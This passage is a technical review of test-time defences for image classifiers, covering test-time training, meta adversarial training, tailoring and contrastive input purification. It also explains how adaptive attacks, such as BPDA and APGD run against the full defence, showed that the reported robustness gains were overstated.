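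The procedure multiplies prediction time by twice the batch size times the number of steps. With 32 copies per batch, ten steps would take 640 times as long as a plain prediction, which is comparable to SOAP's factor of 518. Sun and colleagues suggest reducing this by taking one step at ten times the learning rate, which worked almost as well as ten steps. They also suggest skipping the update when the rotation loss is below a threshold, because about 80% of test pictures had a loss so low that the update made little difference. Skipping is sensible for foggy photographs but risky under attack, because an attacker can avoid the update by keeping the rotation loss below the threshold.

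An online version takes a single step per picture and carries the updated weights over to the next one. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 simulated corruptions, each at its most severe level. Adversarial logit pairing, in the last row, is a variant of adversarial training that trains the network to give similar scores to a picture and its attacked version.

| Method | Clean pictures | Gaussian noise | Fog | Average of 15 corruptions |
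|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 91.1% | 49.5% | 71.9% | 65.4% |
| Joint training, weights fixed at test time | 91.9% | 50.6% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Test-time training with reset | 92.1% | 54.4% | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| Test-time training, online | 91.8% | 74.2% | 83.1% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 83.5% | 77.3% | 35.2% | 70.0% |

With the weights reset after every picture, the test-time steps add 2.3 points to joint training. The online version, which carries the weights over, adds nearly 13 because it can learn from thousands of pictures with the same corruption. A defender can't count on that larger gain under attack, since the attacker computes a separate perturbation for every picture. Carrying weights over also lets an attacker submit pictures meant only to spoil the weights for later users. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time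 Adaptation* that earlier work may have overstated this danger by giving the attacker too much knowledge, but resetting after every picture avoids it altogether.

Adversarial logit pairing does very well on noise, but it halves accuracy on fog and lowers accuracy on clean pictures by nearly eight points. Sun and colleagues attribute this trade-off to using one fixed decision boundary for every perturbation, which means training smooths the boundary everywhere. A network that adjusts its boundary to each picture might avoid this trade-off, and test-time training does not reduce clean accuracy. This makes it attractive as a defence, but Sun and colleagues did not report any attack on it.

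*Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) includes such a test, treating adversarial pictures as one more kind of unfamiliar data. The unadapted network misclassified 93.07% of them. Test-time training reduced the errors substantially, especially in methods that train on the network's own predictions for altered copies of the picture. The paper attributes this to the random alterations smoothing out the adversarial noise. That explanation is plausible, but it is also a reason for caution, because SOAP too did well until the attack took the defence into account.

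### When a gradient step helps

Lowering the rotation loss is only useful if it lowers the classification loss as well. Let $g_{\text{cls}}$ and $g_{\text{aux}}$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the encoder's weights $\theta$. One step of test-time training with learning rate $\lambda$ moves the weights to $\theta - \lambda g_{\text{aux}}$. Suppose that the classification loss is $\beta$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of distance the weights move. Then

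$$L_{\text{cls}}(\theta - \lambda g_{\text{aux}}) \;\le\; L_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \;-\; \lambda \langle g_{\text{cls}}, g_{\text{aux}}\rangle \;+\; \frac{\lambda^2 \beta}{2}\,\lVert g_{\text{aux}} \rVert^2$$

The inner product $\langle g_{\text{cls}}, g_{\text{aux}}\rangle$ is positive when the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. The term containing it shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$, while the last term shrinks with $\lambda^2$. A positive inner product therefore guarantees a lower classification loss if the learning rate is small enough.

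For example, an encoder with two weights might have gradients $g_{\text{cls}} = (3, 1)$ and $g_{\text{aux}} = (1, 2)$, with $\beta = 10$. The inner product is $3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 5$, and the squared length of $g_{\text{aux}}$ is also 5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the classification loss falls by at least $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$. At learning rates of 0.2 or more, the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall.

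If $g_{\text{cls}}$ is $(-3, 1)$ instead, the inner product is $-1$. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the step then raises the classification loss by at least 0.1, and it would raise the loss at any other learning rate too.

The theorem of Sun and colleagues fixes the learning rate in advance. If the inner product exceeds some positive number $c$ and neither gradient is longer than $G$, the inequality shows that a step with $\lambda = c/(\beta G^2)$ lowers the classification loss by more than $c^2/(2\beta G^2)$. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, but the inequality needs only smoothness.

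The main problem is the condition itself, which a defender cannot check because $g_{\text{cls}}$ depends on the true label. Sun and colleagues checked it afterwards using the labels, on 75 test sets covering every corruption at five levels of severity. The average inner product on a test set correlated at 0.93 with the improvement from test-time training, which strongly supports the explanation. However, each point in that correlation is an average over thousands of pictures with a natural corruption, so the correlation is weak evidence about a single picture that somebody has chosen to violate the condition.

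### How an attacker changes the alignment

Both gradients depend on the picture. For a small linear model, Sun and colleagues work out exactly how. Let the encoder be a matrix $A$, the main head a vector $v$ and the auxiliary head a vector $w$, and let both tasks predict a number, with correct answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ and half the squared error as the loss. Then

$$\langle g_{\text{cls}}, g_{\text{aux}}\rangle = (y_1 - v^\top A x)\,(y_2 - w^\top A x)\,(v^\top w)\,\lVert x \rVert^2$$

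Training fixes $v^\top w$, and the last factor is never negative. The two bracketed terms are the errors on the two tasks, and whoever controls $x$ can change both.

To see how much this helps an attacker, let $A$ be the identity matrix, $v = (1, 0)$, $w = (1, 2)$, $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 3$. The clean input is $(0.8,\ 1.0)$, the attacker may change each entry by 0.3, and the defender takes one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

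| Input | Error on main task | Error on auxiliary task | Error on main task after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (0.8, 1.0) | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Attack that ignores the defence: (0.5, 1.0) | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.438 |
| Attack that takes it into account: (0.5, 1.3) | 0.500 | −0.1 | 0.519 |

The attack designed without considering the defence raises the auxiliary error as a side effect, and the step then repairs part of the damage, as test-time defences are meant to do. But the main head does not use the second entry, so the attacker can change it freely to push the auxiliary error below zero. The attack then does the same damage before the step, and the step adds to it. If the attacker stopped at $(0.6,\ 1.2)$, the auxiliary error would be zero and there would be no update.

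Real networks don't cleanly separate the inputs that affect the auxiliary loss from those that affect the classification, so an attacker who steers the auxiliary loss will usually do less damage to the classification. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 entries the attacker can change. The attacker would lose this freedom only if the two tasks coincided, and then the defender would need the label.

An auxiliary task can also become useless without any attack. Compared with joint training, test-time training with reset raised accuracy on video frames from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships and from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs, but left it at 70.2% for aeroplanes. Sun and colleagues found that most of the aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation. When the auxiliary head can already predict the rotation almost perfectly, the gradient is nearly zero and the encoder hardly changes.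 In other frames, a plane in an empty sky looked plausible at any angle. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't add black margins, but can search for a fainter pattern that has the same effect on the auxiliary head.

Finding such pictures is harder than attacking a static model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, describe it as a bilevel problem, in which the attacker's search over pictures contains the defender's search over weights. For one fine-tuning step, with $\theta' = \theta - \lambda \nabla_\theta L_{\text{aux}}(x; \theta)$, the chain rule gives the exact gradient:

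$$\frac{d}{dx} L_{\text{cls}}(x, y; \theta') = \nabla_x L_{\text{cls}}(x, y; \theta') \;-\; \lambda\, \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L_{\text{aux}}(x; \theta)\big]\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{cls}}(x, y; \theta')$$

The first term treats the adapted weights as fixed. An attacker who keeps only this term and recomputes $\theta'$ before every attack step is using the counterpart of BPDA for weights. The second term accounts for how each pixel changes the adapted weights, and the attacker needs it to find the harmful input in the bottom row of the table. Standard software can compute this term for one or ten fine-tuning steps, though it takes more time and memory. Because the crops and flips are random, the attacker also needs to average over several runs, as with any random defence.

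### A shifted bias and a corrected picture

Fine-tuning has far more numbers to adjust than purification, and for one simple kind of network it can do everything that purification can. A fully connected first layer multiplies the picture by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. If a purifier adds a correction $\delta$, the layer computes

$$W(x + \delta) + b = Wx + (b + W\delta)$$

A defender can leave the picture unchanged and instead add $W\delta$ to the first layer's bias, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $\delta$ is the change a purifier would make to the picture. This layer, and therefore every later one, then gives exactly the same output as it would for the purified picture. For example, suppose the layer has three units that take two pixel values as input, with weights $(2, -1)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the purifier lowers the first value by 8 and raises the second by 8.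 Shifting the three biases by $-24$, $24$ and $0$ has the same effect.

A layer with more units than inputs always has some bias shifts that no change to the picture can reproduce. To shift only the third unit, for example, a correction would have to keep $2\delta_1 - \delta_2$ and $3\delta_2$ at zero, which forces both pixels to stay unchanged. A bias shift of $W\delta$ also has the same effect as adding $\delta$ to every picture, whereas each picture needs its own correction. The reset therefore lets the defender compute a new shift for each one.

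A suitable bias shift exists, but gradient descent won't necessarily find it. Let $u$ be the gradient of the self-supervised loss with respect to the layer's output. A plain gradient step on the bias changes that output by $-\lambda u$, while the same step on the picture changes it by $-\lambda W W^\top u$. The two defences can therefore move the output in different directions, even with the same loss and starting point. With the weights above and $u = (1, 0, 0)$, the bias step moves it in the direction $(-1, 0, 0)$ and the picture step in the direction $(-5, 3, -1)$.

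Changing the input is not equivalent to shifting the first layer's biases when that layer is convolutional, as it is in nearly all image classifiers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter has one bias that applies at every position. If a purifier changes one pixel, the layer's output changes only around that pixel, whereas a bias shift changes a filter's output by the same amount everywhere. Away from the image's borders, a bias shift can therefore reproduce only corrections that change each filter's output evenly, such as making the whole image slightly redder.

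Letting the defender change the filters too does not make adapting the layer equivalent to correcting the picture. A layer with 64 filters that each cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 1,728 weights and 64 biases, or 1,792 adjustable numbers, while a correction to a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. For a given picture, the layer's output changes in proportion to the adjustments, so adjusting 1,792 numbers can't reproduce every effect of changing 3,072 pixel values independently. Later layers may compensate for some of this, but there is no general guarantee that they can.

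Even where fine-tuning can do more, it need not be more robust. Alet, Bauza and colleagues, in *Tailoring* (2021), write the contest between attacker and defender roughly as

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \min_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le r}\; L_{\text{cls}}(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta + \Delta)$$

where $\delta$ is now the attacker's perturbation and $r$ limits how far the defender may move the weights. If the defender could really solve the inner problem, more freedom could only help, since a minimum over a larger set is never higher. As Alet and colleagues point out, though, the defender has to minimise a label-free loss in place of $L_{\text{cls}}$. With a substitute loss, a larger set also contains more weights that have a low loss and give the wrong answer, and an attacker can aim for those. A purifier that may change each pixel by 8/255 is at least confined to pictures that look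 much like the input.

Changing the weights also has practical drawbacks. *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (2023), which proposes a purifier, notes that weight adaptation requires access to the weights, cannot work on a frozen model and may keep several versions of the model in memory at once. But the two approaches can be combined. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024) finds that training on the network's own predictions at test time complements input purification. Its classifiers label 3D point clouds rather than photographs, so the finding may not carry over, but it fits the observation that outside fully connected layers neither method is a special case of the other.

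### Meta adversarial training

Joint training does not specifically align the gradients of the two tasks. Meta-learning makes this alignment part of the training objective by training the starting weights to work well after a fine-tuning step. *MT3* (2021) applied meta-learning to test-time training on single images and raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 by 6.6 points over the method of Sun and colleagues, which scored about 69%. It also replaced rotation prediction with another self-supervised task, which may account for some of the improvement.

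Huang, Liu, Salzmann, Süsstrunk and Zhang brought the idea to adversarial examples in *Improving Adversarial Defense with Self-supervised Test-time Fine-tuning* (2021), later reworked as *Test-time Adaptation for Better Adversarial Robustness*, a submission to ICLR 2023. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they start from an adversarially trained network. They want to improve its generalisation, because it resists attacks on its training pictures much better than attacks on new ones. Fine-tuning on the new picture is meant to narrow this gap.

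Their meta adversarial training puts the fine-tuning step inside the training loop. With one step, and with $x'$ for an attacked training picture, the objective is in outline

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{cls}}\big(x',\, y;\; \theta - \lambda \nabla_\theta L_{\text{aux}}(x'; \theta)\big)\Big]$$

Each round attacks a batch of pictures, takes the self-supervised step that the defender would take at test time, measures the classification loss after that step, and adjusts the starting weights to lower it. Expanding the loss for a small $\lambda$ shows what this rewards:

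$$L_{\text{cls}}(\theta - \lambda g_{\text{aux}}) \approx L_{\text{cls}}(\theta) - \lambda \langle g_{\text{cls}}, g_{\text{aux}} \rangle$$

The first part is the ordinary adversarial training loss, and the second is the inner product from the theorem of Sun and colleagues. Two candidate sets of weights might both have a classification loss of 1.0 on an attacked picture, but inner products of 5 and −1. Ordinary adversarial training would rate them equally. With a learning rate of 0.1, their losses after the step are about 0.5 and 1.1, so meta adversarial training would rate the first much better.

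What the network learns depends heavily on how the training attack produces $x'$. If the attack targets the starting weights and ignores the fine-tuning step, the network learns aligned gradients on the kind of picture that an attacker unaware of the step would submit. This is the middle row of the table in the linear example above, where the step already helped. Training against the bottom row requires an attack that differentiates through the step, which adds mixed second derivatives to every iteration of an attack that already makes adversarial training computationally demanding. Exact meta-training differentiates the loss after the step with respect to the weights, and an adaptive attacker needs the same machinery with respect to the pixels, which weakens the claim that such defences are too complicated to attack.

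In the reworked version, Huang and colleagues add a theoretical argument that, under suitable assumptions, the Bayes-optimal robust estimator has to adapt at test time. This estimator has the lowest expected loss under attack, given the training data. Standard adversarial training picks one set of weights for all inputs, so it can fall short of that optimum even with perfect optimisation.

A model with a single weight shows how this can happen. Suppose the input is one number $x$, the correct answer is $x$, the model predicts $wx$, and an attacker may shift the input by up to 1. For a weight between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is $(1 - w)|x| + w$. When $|x|$ is greater than 1, the best weight is 1, which gives an error of 1. When $|x|$ is less than 1, the best weight is 0, which ignores the input and gives an error of $|x|$.

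If half of the inputs are 0.5 and the other half are 10, the best fixed weight is 1, which gives an error of 1 on both. A defender who chooses the weight after seeing the input can do better. Attacked versions of 0.5 lie between −0.5 and 1.5, and attacked versions of 10 lie between 9 and 11, so the defender can always tell them apart. With a weight of 0 for the small inputs and 1 for the large ones, the errors are 0.5 and 1.

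However, "use 0 below 5 and 1 above" is itself a fixed rule, and a slightly larger static model could contain it, so whether a model needs to adapt always depends on the class of models considered. Sun and colleagues grant that any variable decision boundary, including their own, is fixed in a large enough class of models, but reply that no finite amount of data would be enough to learn in a class that large. This is a fair defence of adaptation in general, but it does not settle how much a modern network, which can represent very complicated rules, would gain from it. The example also assumes that the defender can tell the two cases apart after the attack. With inputs of 0.5 and 1.5, the attacked versions would overlap, and the attacker could induce the wrong choice of weight. Finally, the argument about the optimal estimator does not imply that lowering a self-supervised loss, such as a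 rotation loss, brings the model closer to that estimator.

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2021) gave an early account of the experiments in its announcement of a seminar by Zhichao Huang in April 2021. The announcement reports consistent improvements in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (a similar dataset with larger pictures), with several self-supervised tasks and under white-box and black-box attacks. The papers also include tests on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The announcement contains no figures and no comparison with SOAP. Comparing published numbers would be misleading anyway, because SOAP's networks had no adversarial training and its original results came from transfer attacks.

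Researchers use "white-box" both for an attacker who knows the whole defence and for one who has the static model's weights and attacks that model, so the term alone doesn't show whether the attack went through the fine-tuning step. In the second case, the results come from transfer attacks, which favour the defence. The right baseline for measuring the gain from fine-tuning is the same meta-trained network with fine-tuning switched off. A comparison with ordinary adversarial training would also count any gain from better starting weights produced by meta-training.

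### Tailoring

In experiments, Alet and colleagues fine-tuned a network on every query with a label-free loss, a method they call tailoring. Meta-tailoring also trains the starting weights for this fine-tuning, in the same two-level way as meta adversarial training. The researchers argue that a label-free loss is normally minimised only on the training data, so it generalises imperfectly to new inputs, and that minimising it on the query itself removes this gap.

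The clearest test of tailoring is a physics task in which a network predicts the motion of five planets. The label-free loss measures how far a prediction violates the conservation of energy and momentum. Ordinary training gave an error of 0.041, and ten steps of tailoring reduced it to 0.038. Meta-tailoring with ten steps reached 0.026, but the same meta-trained network reached 0.030 without any steps at test time. So about three quarters of the improvement came from training and doesn't slow prediction. If meta adversarial training behaves in the same way, most of its gain comes from the static model rather than the test-time defence.

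Alet and colleagues also tested image classification on clean CIFAR-10 images. Meta-tailoring improved accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 points, about as much as doubling the labelled data would have. Test-time training with rotation prediction made the same network worse, despite extensive tuning. Alet and colleagues suspect that it helps only when there is a shift between training and test data. The difference matters for a defence because most images that a deployed classifier receives are presumably not adversarial.

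For speed, the CNGrad algorithm adapts only added scale and shift parameters, which make up around 1% of the network. Scaling and shifting are simple operations, so a graphics processor can handle many pictures at once with different parameters for each.

For adversarial examples, Alet and colleagues chose a loss that encourages local smoothness by penalising the difference in direction between the features of the picture and those of a noisy copy. Adversarial training is meant to make the network smooth around all its training pictures, which uses up capacity, while their method, tailoring, encourages smoothness only around the picture being classified.

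The evaluation used certificates instead of attacks. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation with an l2 norm below a certain radius can change the outcome. The theorem holds for any underlying classifier, including one that fine-tunes itself, provided that it is fine-tuned separately on each noisy copy. No adaptive attack can push accuracy below the certified figure, a guarantee that SOAP's evidence lacks.

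The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs (1,000 classes) certified beyond each radius, first for randomized smoothing alone and then with meta-tailoring.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% → 72% | 49% → 55% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0.470 → 0.494 |
| 0.50 | 57% → 66% | 46% → 54% | 37% → 42% | 29% → 31% | 0.720 → 0.819 |
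| 1.00 | 44% → 52% | 38% → 45% | 33% → 36% | 26% → 31% | 0.863 → 1.032 |

The average radius grows by 5.1%, 13.8% and 19.6%, and on CIFAR-10 by 8.6%, 10.4% and 19.2%. At the middle noise level, the gain is nine points at radius 0 but only two at radius 1.5, so much of the gain seems to come from better accuracy on noisy pictures rather than resistance to larger perturbations.

The baseline figures come from another paper. Alet and colleagues started from the published weights for randomized smoothing and trained them further. Their table has no row for the meta-trained network without tailoring, which would be the most useful comparison to add given the planet experiment. They acknowledge that newer smoothing methods sometimes beat their results, but expect that meta-tailoring would improve those methods too.

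The certificates are hard to compare with robust accuracy at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of l2 size 1.74. ImageNet pictures have many more values. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, even a certified radius of 3.0, the largest that Alet and colleagues list, covers arbitrary changes of only about 2/255 per value. At the highest noise level, meta-tailoring raises the share of pictures certified at that radius from 12% to 15%.

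## Purifying inputs for a classifier that is already adversarially trained

SOAP purifies inputs for networks that were not adversarially trained. In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) instead put a purifier in front of networks that other groups had already adversarially trained, and kept the networks' weights fixed.

### A loss that needs other pictures

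The purifier lowers a contrastive loss, which is low when the network can recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture. A small add-on network turns the classifier's last features before the class scores into a shorter list of numbers, $z$. Mao and colleagues trained only this add-on, and only on clean pictures.

When a picture arrives, the defence makes four copies of it with random crops and colour changes. It does the same with some other pictures. Two copies of one picture form a positive pair, and copies of two different pictures form a negative pair. For a positive pair $i, j$ the loss is

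$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists (1 if they point the same way) and the sum runs over the positive partner and all the negatives. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.2, exaggerates differences. The full loss averages this over all positive pairs. The negatives are necessary because without them the add-on could get a perfect score in training by giving every picture the same $z$.

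An invented example with one positive partner and two negatives shows how the loss behaves:

| Picture | Cosine with the positive | Cosines with the negatives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Attacked | 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.0 | 0.76 |
| Clean, but with one negative replaced | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.0 | 0.33 |

The attack makes the copies less like each other and more like a different picture, which raises the loss and gives the purifier something to correct. In the bottom row, the picture hasn't changed, but its loss is almost five times as high. The correction, and so possibly the final label, depends on which other pictures serve as negatives.

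Purification starts from a little random noise and takes 40 gradient descent steps. Each pixel value may move by up to 16/255, twice the attacker's limit. Blurring had to be removed from the list of random alterations because it biased the purifier towards corrections that were too smooth.

### The claim that attackers cannot touch the signal

Mao and colleagues think the method works because natural images have an intrinsic structure that attacks damage as a side effect. They also claim a guarantee that even the strongest attacker cannot manipulate these intrinsic signals, and support it with a theorem and an experiment.

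The theorem relies on Fano's inequality, which sets an upper limit on a classifier's accuracy based on how much information its input carries about the class. Let $Y$ be the class, $X_a$ the attacked picture and $Y^{(s)}$ the correct answer to the self-supervised task. If $Y^{(s)}$ carries information about the class that $X_a$ lacks, written $I(Y; Y^{(s)} \mid X_a) > 0$, then the limit is higher for a classifier that has both.

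A higher limit does not mean higher accuracy, though, and the condition itself is doubtful. In the contrastive task, the correct answer $Y^{(s)}$ is a record of which copies came from the same picture. The defender always has this record, but it looks the same for a horse as for a ship, so it carries no information about the class. Defining $Y^{(s)}$ as the undamaged structure of the clean picture would make it informative, but the defender doesn't have the clean picture.

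For the experiment, Mao and colleagues used the same kind of attack as SOAP's auxiliary-aware one, with a weight $\lambda$ on keeping the self-supervised loss low. On their best network, robust accuracy came out as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Static model | With purification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary attack) | 62.30% | 64.64% |
| 2 | 67.87% | 68.58% |
| 4 | 70.60% | 70.55% |
| 10 | 74.42% | 73.19% |

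At a weight of 4 the purifier no longer helps, and at 10 it does harm, so an attacker can manipulate the signal. But the table shows that doing so in this way isn't worthwhile, because the attack on the classifier loses more strength than the purifier does. Mao and colleagues call this a lose-lose situation for the attacker. They ran all their other tests with a weight of zero, meaning that the attacks targeted the static model.

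As with SOAP, the attack never runs the purifier. Mao and colleagues described an attack that does, alternating between the purifier's correction and the attacker's perturbation, but set it aside because the gradients would be unstable. Unstable gradients only make a defence harder to test, and BPDA, which was designed for this situation, had been available since 2018.

### How a transferred AutoAttack overstates robustness

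The main results cover six networks trained with different variants of adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, under a 200-step Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) and under AutoAttack. Each attack targets the static model, and the purified columns give accuracy after the resulting adversarial images pass through the purifier.

| Training method | CW, static | CW, purified | AutoAttack, static | AutoAttack, purified |
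|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.72% | 56.56% | 53.16% | 60.67% |
| Robust Overfit | 50.33% | 53.48% | 48.95% | 58.20% |
| Bag of Tricks | 54.82% | 57.35% | 54.26% | 61.70% |
| MART | 58.96% | 62.18% | 57.29% | 66.22% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.82% | 61.90% | 60.58% | 67.15% |
| Semi-supervised | 60.90% | 63.83% | 60.22% | 67.79% |

The best network is the semi-supervised one, which was also trained on unlabelled images. Its lowest accuracy after purification is 63.83%, under CW. Purification raises accuracy by one to three points under CW and by six to nine under AutoAttack. Mao and colleagues took their headline gain from the AutoAttack results and reported first place on the AutoAttack leaderboard for CIFAR-10.

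Something is wrong with those columns, because in every row AutoAttack is stronger than the other attack on the static model but weaker on the purified model.

Croce and colleagues traced this to what the AutoAttack software returns when it fails. The software is designed to count how many pictures the network gets right under attack, and what it returns for a picture that survives doesn't affect that count. By default it returns the original picture, as it also does when the network got the picture wrong before the attack.

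The attack returns some pictures unaltered, which matters when somebody passes its output to a different model. *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness* (Lawhon, Mao and Yang, 2022), which later used the same semi-supervised network, reports that its clean accuracy is 89.7%. Of 10,000 test pictures, about 1,030 were therefore misclassified from the start and another 6,022 withstood the attack, and all of these came back unaltered. Fewer than 3,000 of the supposedly attacked pictures contained any perturbation.

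The 6,022 images were therefore easy for the purifier. A fair transfer attack would have given the purifier the highest-loss perturbation of each image, even though that perturbation had failed against the static model. Some of the perturbed images would have been close to the boundary between two classes, and a purifier that changes pixels by up to 16/255 could easily push them across it. The perturbations that succeed are also mild, as they were in the tests of SOAP.

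Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer with both kinds of perturbation. The purified network scored 67.0% on AutoAttack's output, close to the published 67.79%. It scored 63.9% on the highest-loss perturbations that APGD found.

### Attacks on the whole defence

The static network scored 59.4% under the same APGD attack. The purified scores of 63.9% and, in the original worst case, 63.83% were more than four points higher, but they came from transfer attacks. Croce and colleagues then ran APGD on the full defence, using BPDA to approximate gradients through the 40 purification steps and averaging over 16 runs to account for the random crops and noise. Robust accuracy fell to 58.4%, one point below the static network.

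A one-point loss is probably too small to call the purifier harmful, but the four-point gain is gone. When Croce and colleagues fixed the random draws, the figure dropped further, to 56.4%, so some of the remaining resistance came from randomness rather than the optimisation.

The re-test may have used a weaker version of the defence than the original, because its batches were smaller. The released code takes its negatives from the other pictures in the batch, so a smaller batch supplies fewer of them. Mao and colleagues used batches of 512 on this network, spread over several graphics processors, while Croce and colleagues had a single processor and cut the batch to 50. I don't expect a large effect, because both transfer results with the small batch came within a point of the published ones.

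The dependence on the batch also raises a question of fairness, because the attacker in this set-up could alter every picture in the batch. Croce and colleagues therefore wrote a version that uses separate pictures, hidden from the attacker, as negatives. In that version, purification did not improve on the static model, even under transfer attacks. Unless their rewrite has a flaw, the original gain depended on using other attacked pictures as negatives, and a deployed classifier would rarely receive a batch full of attacked pictures.

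The 2022 study covered nine defences in all, with CIFAR-10 as the common test and a separately designed attack for each. Five of them start from an adversarially trained network:

| Defence | Prediction time | Reported | Static model | Transfer attack | Attack on the full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive purifier | 407× | 63.83% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 58.4% |
| Hedge defence | 46× | 65.70% | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
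| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65% | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| Anti-adversaries | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 63.7% | 66.6% |
| SODEF | 2× | 57.76% | 53.9% | 52.2% | not needed |

SODEF, which adapts the model, already fell below its static model under a careful transfer attack. The other four are purifiers.

**Hedge defence** perturbs the picture to raise the cross-entropy summed over all classes, in effect attacking every class at once. Its inventors expected this to weaken a wrong class first, because wrongly classified pictures have stronger gradients. The defence takes 20 steps from a random start. Croce and colleagues computed their attack on a shortened version with five steps, then tested it on the full version. The table shows a network by Gowal and colleagues, where the defence lowers accuracy by two points. On two other robust networks, the defence appeared to gain 6.3 and 9.1 points under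 transfer attacks from the static model, but the better attack reduced these gains to 0.0 and 0.2.

**AID-purifier** trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell attacked pictures from clean ones using the classifier's intermediate activations. It then changes the picture in ten steps to lower the discriminator's estimate that it was attacked. The adaptive attack in the original paper, which used a weighted mix of the classification loss and the discriminator's output, was no stronger than the ordinary attack. APGD with BPDA was much stronger. It lowered the defence's accuracy to 5.5 points below that of its static model on CIFAR-10, and from 23.3% to 18.2% on CIFAR-100.

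AID-purifier appeared to help on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but the static model it was added to was poorly trained. At a budget of 12/255, robust accuracy was 10.5% for the static model and 29.1% with purification. A longer attack with ten restarts reduced the purified model's accuracy to 25.0%, and more computing time might lower it further. That still leaves a gain of 14.5 points, but Croce and colleagues report that standard adversarial training on SVHN can reach more than 40%, so the purifier made up for only part of a failed training run. Retraining the network would be a better way to get a robust classifier for house numbers.

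**Anti-adversaries.** This purifier changes the picture, in two steps, to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts. Suppose the network gives an attacked picture of a horse a probability of 0.55 for deer and 0.40 for horse. The purifier raises the 0.55 to perhaps 0.95, and the answer is still deer. A correct answer would likewise stay correct. Raising a probability that is already above one half can never change the predicted class. Below one half, another class could in principle end up with a higher probability, but Croce and colleagues found that the prediction changed only rarely, and not at all with smaller steps.

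So the defended classifier gives the same labels as the static one, and its true robust accuracy must be the same too. The reported 79.2% is too high because the attacks used to measure it failed. The defended classifier is almost completely confident nearly everywhere, so its loss is flat, which leaves PGD without a gradient and also misleads attacks that rely on the output scores. RayS avoids this problem because it uses only the predicted label, and it reduced the accuracy of both versions to 66.6%. Perturbations made by running APGD on the static model reduced both to 63.7%. Even 63.7% is too high, since the network appears to be the one trained with adversarial weight perturbation in the study by Mao and colleagues, where AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 60.58%.

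### What Croce and colleagues concluded

None of the five defences that start from a robust static model improved on it, and four weakened it. The other four defences start from networks with little or no robustness. Of these, SOAP gained 3.7 points, closed-loop control gained 5.6 (at the smaller budget of 2/255), and a defence that moves the input towards what a discriminator classifies as clean gained 4.9. Score-based purification reached 33.7% robust accuracy, compared with zero for its static model, but this is far below what adversarial training achieves.

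Croce and colleagues call the results disappointing but don't regard the idea as refuted. Nine designs failed, each with its own weakness, but that doesn't prove a tenth must fail. Croce and colleagues also suggest that slowness could become an advantage if the defender's extra computation forced the attacker to do even more. This seems partly optimistic to me, because an attacker may need only one picture that works, while the defender has to purify every incoming picture.

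Their advice for future tests follows from what went wrong. Above all, testers should build an attack for the particular defence. They should also run APGD with several losses on the full defence, try more than one BPDA approximation if the gradients are poor, and average over random draws or fix them. They should transfer attacks from the static model and other robust networks, including perturbations that failed to fool those models, and confirm any gain with attacks that use only scores or only labels.

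### Later claims of gains

Lawhon and colleagues extended the contrastive purifier with two more tasks, rotation prediction and filling in a missing centre of the picture. They hoped that a correction which has to satisfy three losses would be less likely to overfit to one of them. These are their figures for the semi-supervised network:

| Purification | Attacked pictures | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
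| None | 63.9% | 89.7% |
| Contrastive task only | 65.3% | 86.6% |
| Three tasks | 65.6% | 87.7% |

The two extra tasks add 0.3 points under attack, which is within the standard error of 0.4. Compared with the static model, the purifier gains 1.7 points under attack but loses 2.0 on clean pictures. On these numbers, it would raise overall accuracy only if more than half of incoming pictures were attacked.

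The gain is also small compared with the uncertainty about the baseline. Lawhon and colleagues used PGD, which left the static network with 63.9% accuracy, whereas the stronger APGD attack left it with 59.4%. This 4.5-point difference is more than twice the gain from the defence. Lawhon and colleagues state that an attacker who knows the defence can do no better than standard PGD, but they give no figures, and nothing suggests that their attack ran through the purifier.

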